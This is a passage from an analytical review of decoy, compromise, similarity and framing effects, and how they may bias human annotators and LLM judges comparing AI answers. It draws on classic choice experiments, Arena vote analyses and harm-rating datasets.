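| Option | Share in the pair | Share when it dominates a decoy | Share when its competitor does |
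|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, $1.90, quality 65 | 31% | 43% | 19% |
| Beer, $2.80, quality 75 | 69% | 77% | 55% |
| Car, 24 miles per gallon, ride quality 83 | 39% | 62% | 23% |
| Car, 33 miles per gallon, ride quality 73 | 61% | 76% | 33% |

All four options did better with their own decoy than they had in the pair, so all four results go against regularity.

Simonson tested the compromise effect with five other products. An option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the increase was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases. Most of these figures come from comparing one set of three options with another, which can test independence but not regularity. For example, students chose between a $350 television, a $299 one with a slightly worse picture, and a third model. When the third model cost $503, the $350 television was in the middle, and 51%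 of students chose it while 23% chose the $299 one. When the third model cost $146, the $299 television was in the middle, and its share rose to 48% while the $350 one's fell to 43%. The odds of choosing the $350 television over the $299 one therefore fell from 2.2 to 0.9.

The most convincing results come from sets in which students could see the extra option but not choose it. In one example, students chose between two calculator batteries that differed in lifetime and risk of corrosion. When an unavailable 10-hour battery made the 12-hour battery the middle option, 66% chose the 12-hour battery over the 14-hour one. When an unavailable 16-hour battery made the 14-hour battery the middle option, only 40% chose the 12-hour one. Since no one could choose the extra battery, the difference comes from how its presence changed the comparison between the other two.

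Simonson also estimated both effects in log-odds, controlling for how important each student considered the attributes. Dominating a decoy added 1.17 to an option's score when students' choices were confidential, and being in the middle added 0.63. If two options were otherwise equal, these effects would give the favored option 76% and 65% of choices, respectively. Several LLM judges have position effects of similar size.

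### Beyond tables of numbers

These experiments described each product with two numbers. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that the decoy effect depends on that format. When they showed people pictures of apples and oranges, with a moldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy, the effect did not appear. According to *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found the effect in four of five tests with numbers, but in only two of their tests with pictures, verbal descriptions or direct experience, such as tasting a drink.

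Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reached a similar conclusion the same year from 91 choice scenarios. According to Kato and colleagues, Yang and Lynn found a significant decoy effect in 24% of the 37 numerical scenarios and in 4% of the 54 that used images or verbal descriptions. We would expect about 4% even if there were no effect, because a significance test at the usual threshold gives a false positive up to 5% of the time.

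Huber, Payne and Puto replied that these tests often lacked the conditions the effect needs. According to the summary in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, people must not already strongly prefer one of the two main options, and they must easily notice that the target dominates the decoy. They also must not differ too much from one another in how they weigh the attributes, and they must not feel strongly about the decoy itself. A moldy apple may fail this last condition because it could put people off apples altogether.

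The reply explains many of the failures but also narrows the claim. In 2021 Trendl and colleagues tested choices between films under conditions that met all these requirements and estimated the effect at zero.

The largest recent test supports the effect, but only for attributes that people can read directly from a display. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, recruited 2,293 people online after a journal reviewed and accepted their design. Most participants answered 12 questions about products such as laptops and paper towels, with three options each. The study had 24 conditions, which varied the format of the attributes (numbers or bar graphs), the layout (one of two) and the order of the options (one of six).

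Each of the two main options was the target half the time, so without a decoy effect the target would win half of the choices between target and competitor. It won about 60%, and the effect was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 conditions. Judging from the counts, about 6% of all choices went to the decoy, which leaves the target with about 57% of all choices. An option in a pair averages 50%, so the results violate regularity on average.

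The target won 62.3% with numbers and 58.2% with bar graphs, while the two layouts gave nearly identical results. Order mattered more than format. The target won 66.1% when the order was decoy, target, competitor, but 56.1% when it was target, competitor, decoy. Hasan and colleagues suggest that people compare neighboring options more easily, so putting the competitor between the target and the decoy makes the target's advantage over the decoy less obvious.

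The choice of products also mattered. The decoy effect was significant in 20 conditions for two products from an earlier study with strong decoy effects, but in only 11 for three products with new attribute values, though the average for those three still favored the target. These tests had less data than the combined test, so some of the non-significant results may reflect lower statistical power.

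Evidence from real purchases is still weak. Kato and colleagues emailed thousands of creators on a Japanese subscription site, encouraging them to add a decoy plan that cost more than an existing plan but offered nothing extra. Only 4.4% of the invited creators in the analysis did so. Sales rose significantly among creators with middling sales, but the estimates are very imprecise because so few took part.

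### Answers written in prose

AI answers don't come with accuracy or brevity scores, so an annotator has to read all three answers, compare them on each attribute, and notice that A is better than D on both. The tests with verbal descriptions suggest that people often fail to do this. However, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) cites a 1999 study in which Slaughter and colleagues found a decoy effect when people judged job candidates on video without any numerical data.

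An annotator may also form one overall impression of each answer instead of comparing separate qualities. If accuracy and brevity count equally, the totals are 13 for A, 14 for B and 11 for D. D is then worse than both A and B, so including it does not favor A over B.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* makes this point with shapes. Suppose people are choosing the largest of three rectangles. The target and competitor both have an area of 50 units, and the decoy has an area of 40. The decoy is as wide as the target but not as tall, so the target dominates it. The competitor is taller and narrower than both, so it doesn't dominate the decoy. People would notice this difference if they compared widths and heights, but if they compared areas they would only see that the decoy is the smallest.

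The researchers first tested the shapes in pairs. With star-like shapes, the target's advantage over the decoy was much clearer than the competitor's, but with rectangles it was only slightly clearer. When all three shapes appeared in a triangle, the stars produced a decoy effect and the rectangles produced none on average. In this account, the decoy effect depends on whether the target beats the decoy more clearly than the competitor does when people judge the options as wholes.

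An AI answer is more likely to act as a decoy when annotators can easily see that it is worse than another answer. If answer D has the same structure as answer A but adds an error and a padded introduction, an annotator can compare them almost line by line. The comparison takes much more work when three models have written unrelated answers. An interface that asks for separate accuracy and brevity scores before the final choice might also strengthen the effect, because annotators could then compare numbers instead of prose.

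The effect may also be smaller in annotation work because an annotator may judge hundreds of answers, and earlier research suggested that context effects weaken when people make many similar choices. Hasan and colleagues limited each person to 12 questions, with an unrelated task halfway through, for this reason. The nine-point gain found in 1982 is therefore probably too high an estimate for ordinary prose.

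### Why the neighboring option gains

Simonson's explanation is that people who cannot decide between two options look for a reason to pick one. An annotator may not know whether A's accuracy is worth more than B's brevity, but can still see that A is better than D in every way. With E in the set, the annotator's reason for picking A can be that it combines accuracy and brevity.

To test this, Simonson told some students that their choices would remain confidential and others that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. He measured the decoy effect as the difference between an option's share when it dominated the decoy and its share when its competitor did. This effect was about 17 points larger among students who expected an evaluation. The compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger, although it had grown significantly in his pilot study. The explanation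 therefore has better support for decoys than for middle options. If it also holds for annotators, requiring them to defend their verdicts could make a decoy more influential.

Huber and colleagues considered another explanation, that a decoy changes how large a difference on an attribute looks. A and B have brevity scores of 4 and 8. A decoy at (9, 2) widens the range of scores from 4–8 to 2–8, which may make B's four-point lead look smaller. If so, a decoy at (9, 2) should help A more than one at (9, 3). But the two kinds of decoy were equally effective in the experiment, so range alone is not enough to explain the results.

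Alternatively, people may compare the options two at a time, one attribute at a time, and choose the option that wins the most comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons each option wins in the AI example.

| Choice set | A's wins | B's wins | Third answer's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | – |
| A, B and D (8, 3) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and E (10, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When only A and B are compared, each wins on one attribute. Adding D gives A two more wins but B only one, so A moves ahead. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) builds a formal model on a similar idea, in which a decoy reverses a choice by changing how the options rank on each attribute. In the example, B drops from second to third for accuracy, while A is no longer last for brevity.

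Counting wins produces a decoy effect without any change in how much people value accuracy or brevity. The strong effect of placing the target next to the decoy also fits an explanation based on comparisons. But counting leaves all three answers tied when E is present, so it does not explain the compromise effect. It also implies that D should help A more than a decoy at (9, 3), which ties with A for accuracy. Huber and colleagues found the opposite in 1982, though the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that people may find dominance harder to see when they have to check both attributes.

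A third explanation is that people dislike extremes because they weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages. Suppose we score an answer by adding up the points by which it beats each of the others, then subtracting twice the points by which it falls short.

- With only A and B, A gets 3 − 8 = −5 and B gets 4 − 6 = −2, so B leads by three.
- With E added, A stays at −5, because its two-point lead over E in brevity cancels its doubled one-point deficit in accuracy. B drops to −4, because E beats it by four points for accuracy, and its lead shrinks to one.
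- With D added instead, A gets −3 and B gets −1, so B's lead shrinks to two.

This rule helps A in both cases, so aversion to disadvantages could contribute to the decoy effect as well as the compromise effect. The result depends on the factor of two, which is only an illustration. If advantages and disadvantages counted equally, adding either D or E would widen B's lead from two points to three.

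The explanations do not exclude one another. Someone may dislike a large disadvantage, for example, and also find a middle answer easier to defend.

### Choosing the middle as an inference

Birger Wernerfelt, a marketing scholar, argued in 1995 that choosing the middle option can be rational. People often know how their tastes compare with other people's, but not which product suits those tastes. If the products on offer reflect what buyers want, a person with average tastes can infer that the middle product is probably the right one.

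The same reasoning could apply to the length of AI answers. Suppose an annotator wants about as much detail as most people do but doesn't know how long a good answer about mortgages should be. If the answers have 150, 400 and 1,000 words, the annotator picks the one with 400. If they have 50, 150 and 400 words, the annotator picks the one with 150. The annotator's choice between the 150-word and 400-word answers reverses even though their taste for detail stays the same.

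This inference is only as reliable as the information in the choice set. Shops tend to stock what people buy, while a set of AI answers shows what a few models happened to write. If all the models are wordy, the middle answer is wordy too. An annotator who knew how developers had picked the answers would have less reason to choose the middle one.

Simonson's experiment partly tests Wernerfelt's explanation, because he told students the full range of each attribute on the market. Calculators, for example, had between 6 and 98 functions. Students therefore did not have to guess the range from the three calculators in front of them, yet middle options still gained. This counts somewhat against the explanation but does not rule it out, since a range does not show what most buyers choose.

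Choosing the middle can also be sensible when people do not know the tastes of those who will evaluate their choice, because, as Simonson points out, the middle option has the smallest maximum error. Annotators who judge on behalf of unknown users are in a similar position. An annotator who picks A from A, B and E for this reason is hedging between users with different tastes, so the choice is little evidence that the annotator prefers A to B.

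### Language models as choosers

Valkanova and Yordanov tested decoys on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. They told each model to act as a recruiter and pick the best candidate for one of six jobs, based on two equally important qualifications. For a nursing job, the target had three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care. The competitor had six and three, and the decoy had two and five. The researchers averaged the results over every order of the candidates, so a preference for one position in the list could not explain them.

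Adding the decoy raised the target's share above its share in the pair for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4, which violates regularity. The exception was GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, but an effect appeared there too when the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target.

They also moved the third candidate through every combination of qualifications. When it was worse than only one of the other two, whether the target or the competitor, it helped that candidate, as the theory predicts. It had little influence when it was worse than both.

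GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, and GPT-3.5 showed weaker signs. Adding a candidate with one year of one qualification and eight of the other made the target the middle option and raised its share. A warning about decoys in the prompt did not remove the decoy effect.

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for the similarity, decoy, compromise and repulsion effects (in repulsion, a decoy makes people avoid the target). They found all four, though the positions that produced each effect differed somewhat from those in people. The models' choices still depended on context when they were asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons. The one-page abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much the effects matter.

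Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of the classic experiments, so a model might choose the target in these tests because the question resembles a textbook example. Researchers can reduce this risk by inventing new options, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) did to test both effects on models that imitate particular people.

A similar but inferior option does not always help the option it resembles. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options, on tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions into categories. Adding a category that resembled a wrong answer took probability from that answer and raised the log-odds of the correct one by 0.099. This is a similarity effect, the opposite of the decoy effect. The new category was a poor choice, but the wrong answer did not dominate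 it as A dominates D, because categories do not have separate scores for qualities like accuracy and brevity.

### People and models judging the same pages

*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) is the closest comparison between people and language models judging prose. The study analyzed data from 540 people who searched for information about COVID-19 treatments and rated the credibility of web pages on a five-point scale. The search results included a target page with misinformation and a page with correct information. Some people's results also included a decoy, a more obviously false page on the same subtopic as the target, while the others' had an ordinary search result in its place.

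Overall, people showed no decoy effect. The target's average rating differed by no more than 0.06 points between the two groups on each of the three topics. Liu and He also looked at smaller groups, such as people who had opened the decoy before the target. The target's rating was significantly higher with a decoy in three of these 12 comparisons and significantly lower in one. With so many comparisons and no consistent pattern, this is weak evidence of a decoy effect.

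Nine language models rated the same pages. For two of them, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, the published averages do not match the test statistics reported with them. The other seven models provide 21 comparisons, one for each of three topics per model.

| How the models saw the search results | Target rated higher with decoy | Target rated lower with decoy | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
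| Four pages of results in turn, with earlier ratings in view | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| One page of results in a fresh prompt | 5 | 6 | 10 |

Liu and He conclude that language models are more prone to decoy effects than people. Their conclusion fits the results in the first row, but in fresh prompts the decoy lowered the target's rating about as often as it raised it. They also ran each prompt 45 times on the same few pages, which shows how models respond to those pages but not how they respond to medical information in general.

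The study also measured ratings instead of choices. A very bad page may make every page beside it look more credible. If the correct page gained as much credibility as the target, the target would have no new advantage over it, and there would be no decoy effect as defined here.

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment that adds a decoy or a middle answer to a set of AI answers shown to human annotators. The argument that either effect occurs in this setting therefore relies on analogy with choices among products, job candidates and web pages. The analogy is strongest when annotators see several answers at once, have almost no preference between the best two, and can easily tell that one answer is a worse version of another.

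Researchers could test for the decoy effect directly by finding pairs of answers, A and B, that annotators choose about equally often, writing a decoy for each answer, and randomly deciding which decoy each annotator sees. If each decoy added nine percentage points to its target's share, A's share would differ by about 18 points between the two groups. With one judgment per person, about 120 annotators in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each decoy added only three points, each group would need about 1,100. By adding a third group that saw only A and B, researchers could tell whether the decoys broke regularity or only independence.

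## Comparisons between near-copies

A decoy draws votes to the answer it resembles, whereas in the similarity effect an added answer takes votes mainly from the one it resembles. Many AI answers closely resemble each other, such as two samples from one model or answers from its successive versions.

### Recordings and buses

The economist Gerard Debreu described the problem in 1960, in a review of the book in which Luce set out his axiom. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) retell his example in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*. A music lover choosing between a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and one of a Debussy quartet is more likely to pick the Beethoven. When a second recording of the Eighth is added, by the same orchestra under a different conductor, the two Beethoven recordings split the choices that had gone to the first, and the Debussy becomes the most likely pick.

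Transport economists later retold the story with a red bus and a blue bus. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a numerical version in which a traveler prefers any bus to the train 60% of the time and doesn't care about the bus's color.

| Choice set | Each bus | Train |
|---|---|---|
| One bus and the train | 60% | 40% |
| Three buses and the train, under Luce's axiom | 27% | 18% |
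| Three buses and the train, if color doesn't matter | 20% | 40% |

Luce's axiom keeps the odds of each bus against the train at 3 to 2, so the train loses more than half its passengers when buses that differ only in color are added. If the traveler ignores color, the train should keep its 40% and the three buses should get 20% each. The odds of a given bus against the train then fall from 1.5 to 0.5, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Regularity holds, because no option's share has gone up.

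Elimination by aspects, a process Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, produces this result. The chooser picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. If the feature is "runs on rails", the train is chosen at once. If it is "stops near my house", only the buses remain. The number of buses affects how they split their share, but not how often the train is chosen.

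### Why near-copies produce one-sided votes

Similarity also affects choices between just two options, though this effect is less well known. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) recounts an example and traces it to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still can't decide between the pony and the better bicycle, but immediately picks the better bicycle over the plain one.

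Suppose a child picks a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one 95% of the time, and is evenly split between the plain bicycle and a pony. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the child must then also pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony 95% of the time. A figure slightly above 50% is much more plausible, but no set of three scores can produce it along with the other two percentages.

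Tversky and Edward Russo found this pattern in a 1969 experiment. They showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which was larger. One rectangle was larger than two others by the same small amount. The inmates picked it 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the other had a different shape.

Louis Thurstone's model of comparative judgment, from 1927, offers an explanation. Each time someone compares two answers, each answer has a momentary appeal, which is its score plus some random noise, and the answer with more appeal wins. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in the two answers has a correlation of ρ (rho). The difference between the two noise terms then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2ρ, or 2(1 − ρ). If A's score is higher by d,

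P(A wins) = Φ(d / √(2(1 − ρ)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As ρ rises, the denominator shrinks and the votes become more one-sided, although the score gap stays the same.

The noise in judgments of near-copies is likely to be correlated because the copies share most of their features. A voter who doesn't want a chatty tone that day will mark down both versions of a chatty model. These penalties cancel when the two versions are compared, leaving the effect of the few details that differ.

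The table shows the calculation for a score gap of 0.5. In the last two columns, the voter calls a tie whenever the two appeals are within 0.5 of each other.

| Correlation ρ | A wins, no ties allowed | Ties | A's share of votes that name a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 26% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 34% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 42% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 49% | 98% |

Near-copies should therefore produce more ties and also more one-sided votes when there is no tie.

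*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) measures how easy two options are to compare by dividing their overall difference in value by the sum of the absolute differences on each attribute. If accuracy and brevity count equally, an answer with scores of 8 and 4 is one point worse overall than the answer that scored 9 for accuracy and 4 for brevity. The two also differ by one point in total, so the ratio is 1, the maximum. An answer with scores of 6 and 8 is one point better overall but differs by seven points in total, so the ratio is 1/7. The paper predicts more room for error in the second comparison, because the voter has to trade accuracy against brevity.

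He and Natenzon study the general family of models in which the score gap is divided by a distance between the options. The family includes elimination by aspects and Thurstone's model with correlated noise. In all of these models, the distance affects how one-sided the votes are, but the higher-scoring option still wins the majority. The models also allow a wider range of win rates than Bradley–Terry does. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C 86% of the time, while these models require only that A beat C more than 60% of the time.

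### Votes between related models on Arena

Bakshi and colleagues tested the prediction for pairs on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024, covering 129 models. They labeled each pair of models by relationship before looking at the votes. A pair could be two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then fitted Bradley–Terry scores with a multiplier, k, for each kind of related pair:

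log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's score − B's score)

Unrelated pairs have a k of 1. A k above 1 means that votes between related models are more decisive than their scores imply.

| Relationship | Multiplier k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Multiplier k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Two sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
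| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. If the noise in unrelated models is uncorrelated, the three multipliers for 2023–24 correspond to noise correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20.

The effect also appears without fitting any multipliers. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues made this comparison for every pair with at least three shared opponents. The direct and implied log-odds matched almost exactly for unrelated pairs, but the direct log-odds were 1.28 times the implied log-odds for two versions of one model.

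Related models also tied more often, as Thurstone's model predicts. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions, 43% between sizes and 35% between unrelated models. The multipliers in the table exclude ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowered them to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size, especially for versions.

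Voters who picked a winner between near-copies agreed with each other more than the scores predicted. Limited attention might have had the opposite effect, since voters who missed the small differences would have voted almost at random, making the votes less one-sided. Some inattentive voters may have called a tie instead of picking a winner.

Timing seems unlikely to explain the multipliers, although Arena shows new models often in their first weeks, frequently against their predecessors. The multipliers barely changed when the researchers gave every model a separate score for each week. Unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

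The 2025 votes (135,634, on 53 newer models) point the same way but are weaker evidence. Together, the three multipliers differed significantly from 1, but there were too few votes to establish each one separately.

### Similar wording

The 2025 data include the text of the answers, so Bakshi and colleagues could test whether similarity itself predicts decisive votes. They measured the average vocabulary overlap between two models' answers and found that an increase of one standard deviation went with a multiplier of 1.12. Once they accounted for this overlap, whether the models were related added almost no predictive power. Similarity of meaning predicted decisive votes less well than shared vocabulary did.

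In a smaller set of votes from the summer of 2024, similar formatting was the best predictor of decisive votes, and whether the models came from the same family still mattered after accounting for the text. In both datasets, surface similarity seemed to matter more than similarity of meaning, but the results differ on whether it explains the whole effect of model family. Neither dataset shows that similar wording causes decisive votes, since related models are alike in other ways too.

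### What changes on the leaderboard

Correcting for these relationships hardly changes Arena's ranking. The average model moved by 2.2 points on Arena's rating scale. The largest move was 8 points, which changes the expected win rate in an even contest by about one percentage point. No two versions or sizes of the same model swapped ranks. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related models had little influence on the scores.

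The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate this win rate with a typical error of three percentage points. When the new version faced only unrelated opponents, the typical error never fell below about 2.5 points, however many votes it received, because the scores imply the wrong odds. Applying multipliers from old votes to new models is not yet a proven substitute for direct votes, since the improvement in predicted win rates was too small to distinguish from zero when the researchers tried it.

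### Adding a near-copy to a set of three

Arena's pairwise votes can't show whether one near-copy takes votes from the other, so Bakshi and colleagues tested this with LLM judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four judges picked the best answer from sets of two or three, making 138,400 judgments.

Suppose answers A and A2 come from related models and answer B from an unrelated one. The researchers measured the log-odds of B against A when the third answer was A2, then replaced A2 with an answer from another unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, the replacement does not change the log-odds. If A2 takes votes mainly from A, the log-odds of B against A are higher with A2 than with its replacement. The researchers rotated the answers through all three positions to balance position effects.

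| Judge | Shift, all prompts pooled | Shift within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.07 | −0.10 |
| Average | +0.10 | +0.03 |

The pooled average shift was +0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), so the judges showed a small similarity effect. By comparison, if A and A2 were exact duplicates and all three answers were equally good, B would get half of the votes and A a quarter, a shift of +0.69.

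The last column compares the odds only among judgments of the same prompt before averaging. The average shift then falls to +0.03, with an interval that includes zero. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 still show a clear effect, but the other two judges do not.

### How pooling can break the axiom

The shift can shrink in this way because pooled choices from different prompts can violate Luce's axiom even if every single choice obeys it. Suppose A and A2 are equally good, and each is preferred to B at odds of 4 to 1 on coding prompts, while B is preferred to each of them at the same odds on poetry prompts.

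| Prompts | A against B | A, A2 and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% – 20% | 44% – 44% – 11% |
| Poetry | 20% – 80% | 17% – 17% – 67% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% – 50% | 31% – 31% – 39% |

Within coding and within poetry, the odds between A and B are the same in both columns. But in the pooled results, adding A2 raises the odds of B against A from 1.0 to 1.3, because A2 takes most of its votes on coding prompts, where A had most of its own. The judges' data fit this explanation, since related models tended to do well on the same prompts. Their win rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.35 for versions and 0.27 for sizes, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models.

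Pooling different people's choices has the same effect. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a market in which half of the buyers want a cheap car and half want a luxurious one. A second cheap car takes buyers only from the first, so the luxury car keeps its share. The market as a whole violates independence, even though no buyer's preferences depend on what else is for sale.

Pooling, like an annotator's changing tastes, cannot by itself break regularity as long as the mix of people and prompts stays the same. It can therefore produce an apparent similarity effect, but not a decoy effect large enough to raise the target's share above its original level.

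Large differences between prompts can also make votes between near-copies look too decisive. Suppose A leads A2 by 0.5 in log-odds on every prompt and wins 62% of their direct comparisons. Against B, A leads by 2 on coding and trails by 2 on poetry, which gives 50% overall. A2 leads B by 1.5 and trails by 2.5, which gives 45%. From the results against B alone, we would expect A to beat A2 only 55% of the time. The differences between prompts bring the overall win rates against B closer to 50%, but they cancel when A is compared directly with A2.

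Bakshi and colleagues looked for this on Arena by sorting prompts into 20 topics and giving each model a separate score for each topic. The multipliers did not shrink, and in the 2025 votes the multiplier for sizes rose from 1.15 to 1.20. Differences between broad topics are therefore not the cause, but prompts within a topic still vary, and two voters may want different things from the same prompt. The Arena votes can't be used to separate these possibilities from correlated noise within a single vote. They show that one score per model is not enough, but they don't show that any voter's preference changes with the comparison.

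Some evidence also comes from people who saw more than two answers. In PRISM, ratings of related models' answers were more correlated than ratings of unrelated models' answers. But when Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated answer as the participant's choice, they found a clear similarity effect for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, with a shift of +0.40 (interval 0.08 to 0.69). This analysis also pools prompts and people.

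### A test with paraphrased labels

Pooling matters less when researchers ask the same question repeatedly and change only the list of options. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* did this in October 2026 with Jev, which returns a probability for each option in a list. The researchers pre-registered their hypotheses and decision rules, made 299,463 calls to Jev, and measured shifts separately for each text it classified.

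Each question first offered two labels, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The researchers then added a paraphrase of the wrong label. The results below are averages over texts for which both original labels had a real chance of being chosen.

| | Correct label | Wrong label and its paraphrase together |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% |
| After, as measured | 64% | 36% |
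| After, under Luce's axiom | about 49% | about 51% |

The correct label kept nearly all of its probability, as it would if the paraphrase and the original wrong label were interchangeable. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with the original wrong label, not half, so Jev did not treat the two as fully interchangeable. The log-odds of the correct label against the original wrong one rose by 0.37, about half of the 0.69 that an even split would produce.

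The merely similar labels also took probability from the wrong label, so the researchers rejected the prediction of an attraction effect. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 after correcting for random variation between calls. Similarity between labels therefore doesn't explain all of the list's effect on Jev's choices.

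The study concerns short classification labels with one correct answer, so it is weak evidence about how a judge would choose among long AI answers. The researchers also tested an obvious remedy, scoring each option separately, using the model Kev-4B. Adding a paraphrase barely changed the model's odds between the two original labels, but the paraphrase took a large share of probability from the correct one, as in the bus example under Luce's axiom. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) proposes using the model's internal representations to estimate how similar the options are, then discounting near-duplicates. This correction is exact only when the duplicates have identical representations.

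## The wording of the task and the labels on the answers

The wording of the question, the instructions to the judge, or a label such as the author's name can change a verdict even when the answers, their order and the choice set stay the same.

### What counts as a framing effect

Strictly, a framing effect is a change in verdict between two wordings that carry the same information. In the standard example, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and to choose between two programs.

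One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first program 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program. The change of wording lowered the log-odds of choosing the first program by 2.2. If a judge had a position term of 1.1, moving an answer from first place to second would lower its log-odds by the same amount.

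Even here, people dispute whether the wordings are equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel reported that the effect vanished when the wording made clear that the numbers were exact, but in 2016 Christina Chick and colleagues still found it after removing the ambiguity.

*FramingQA* (2026) also defines framing by logically equivalent options, but each of its test questions names either the correct answer or a wrong one. Naming an answer can suggest that the person asking believes it, so these versions are not strictly equivalent.

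Changing the criterion can reverse an annotator's choice without any framing effect. For example, a detailed answer about drug doses may be both more helpful and more harmful than a vague one, so an annotator with settled views could choose it when asked which answer is more helpful and reject it when asked which is less harmful.

A label can also add information. If an answer about house wiring carries a licensed electrician's name, an annotator who cannot check the advice has a good reason to prefer it. Experimenters can measure a label's influence by attaching it to answers at random, but finding an influence does not show that annotators are wrong to rely on the label, because it may usually be accurate outside the experiment.

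### Harm ratings of reworded prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for framing effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a program to score how similar prompts were in meaning, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.70 and in which the same person had rated both prompts. This left seven pairs and 100 annotators. They then read the pairs and decided that three were equivalent and that in each of the other four, one prompt was more harmful.

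On the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Pair | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

The first prompt in the reactor pair asks how to override a reactor's boron controls and quickly raise its reactivity while ignoring alarms. The second asks for a plan to maximize power by changing boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0.

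None of the three pairs is strictly equivalent. Maximizing power sounds more like an ordinary engineering goal than rapidly raising reactivity does, and suppressing a shutdown system is different from ignoring an alarm. These differences could justify a modest gap in the ratings, but hardly one of 100 points. The Goldman Sachs prompts are equivalent only in being harmless. One is about the degrees senior executives usually hold, and the other is about where the chief executive studied.

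The security pair conflicts with Ghafouri and colleagues' own rules. Both prompts ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one adds that the aim is not to exploit them. The researchers treated a similar statement of safe intent as a meaningful difference in a pair about self-injury.

The analysis also lacks a control for noise, because nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice. In the security pair, more than a fifth of annotators rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart, but these differences nearly canceled out, as random variation would, and the average moved by only 1.1 points. Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction.

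Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, using two pairs from PluriHarms. Across the pairs, the average ratings of the two wordings differed by a mean of 17.7 points, but only about 13% of participants (two people) gave ratings at least 15 points apart. The reported spread implies a difference of about 26 points for one pair, which is almost impossible if only two people's ratings differed by 15 points or more, so the survey adds little.

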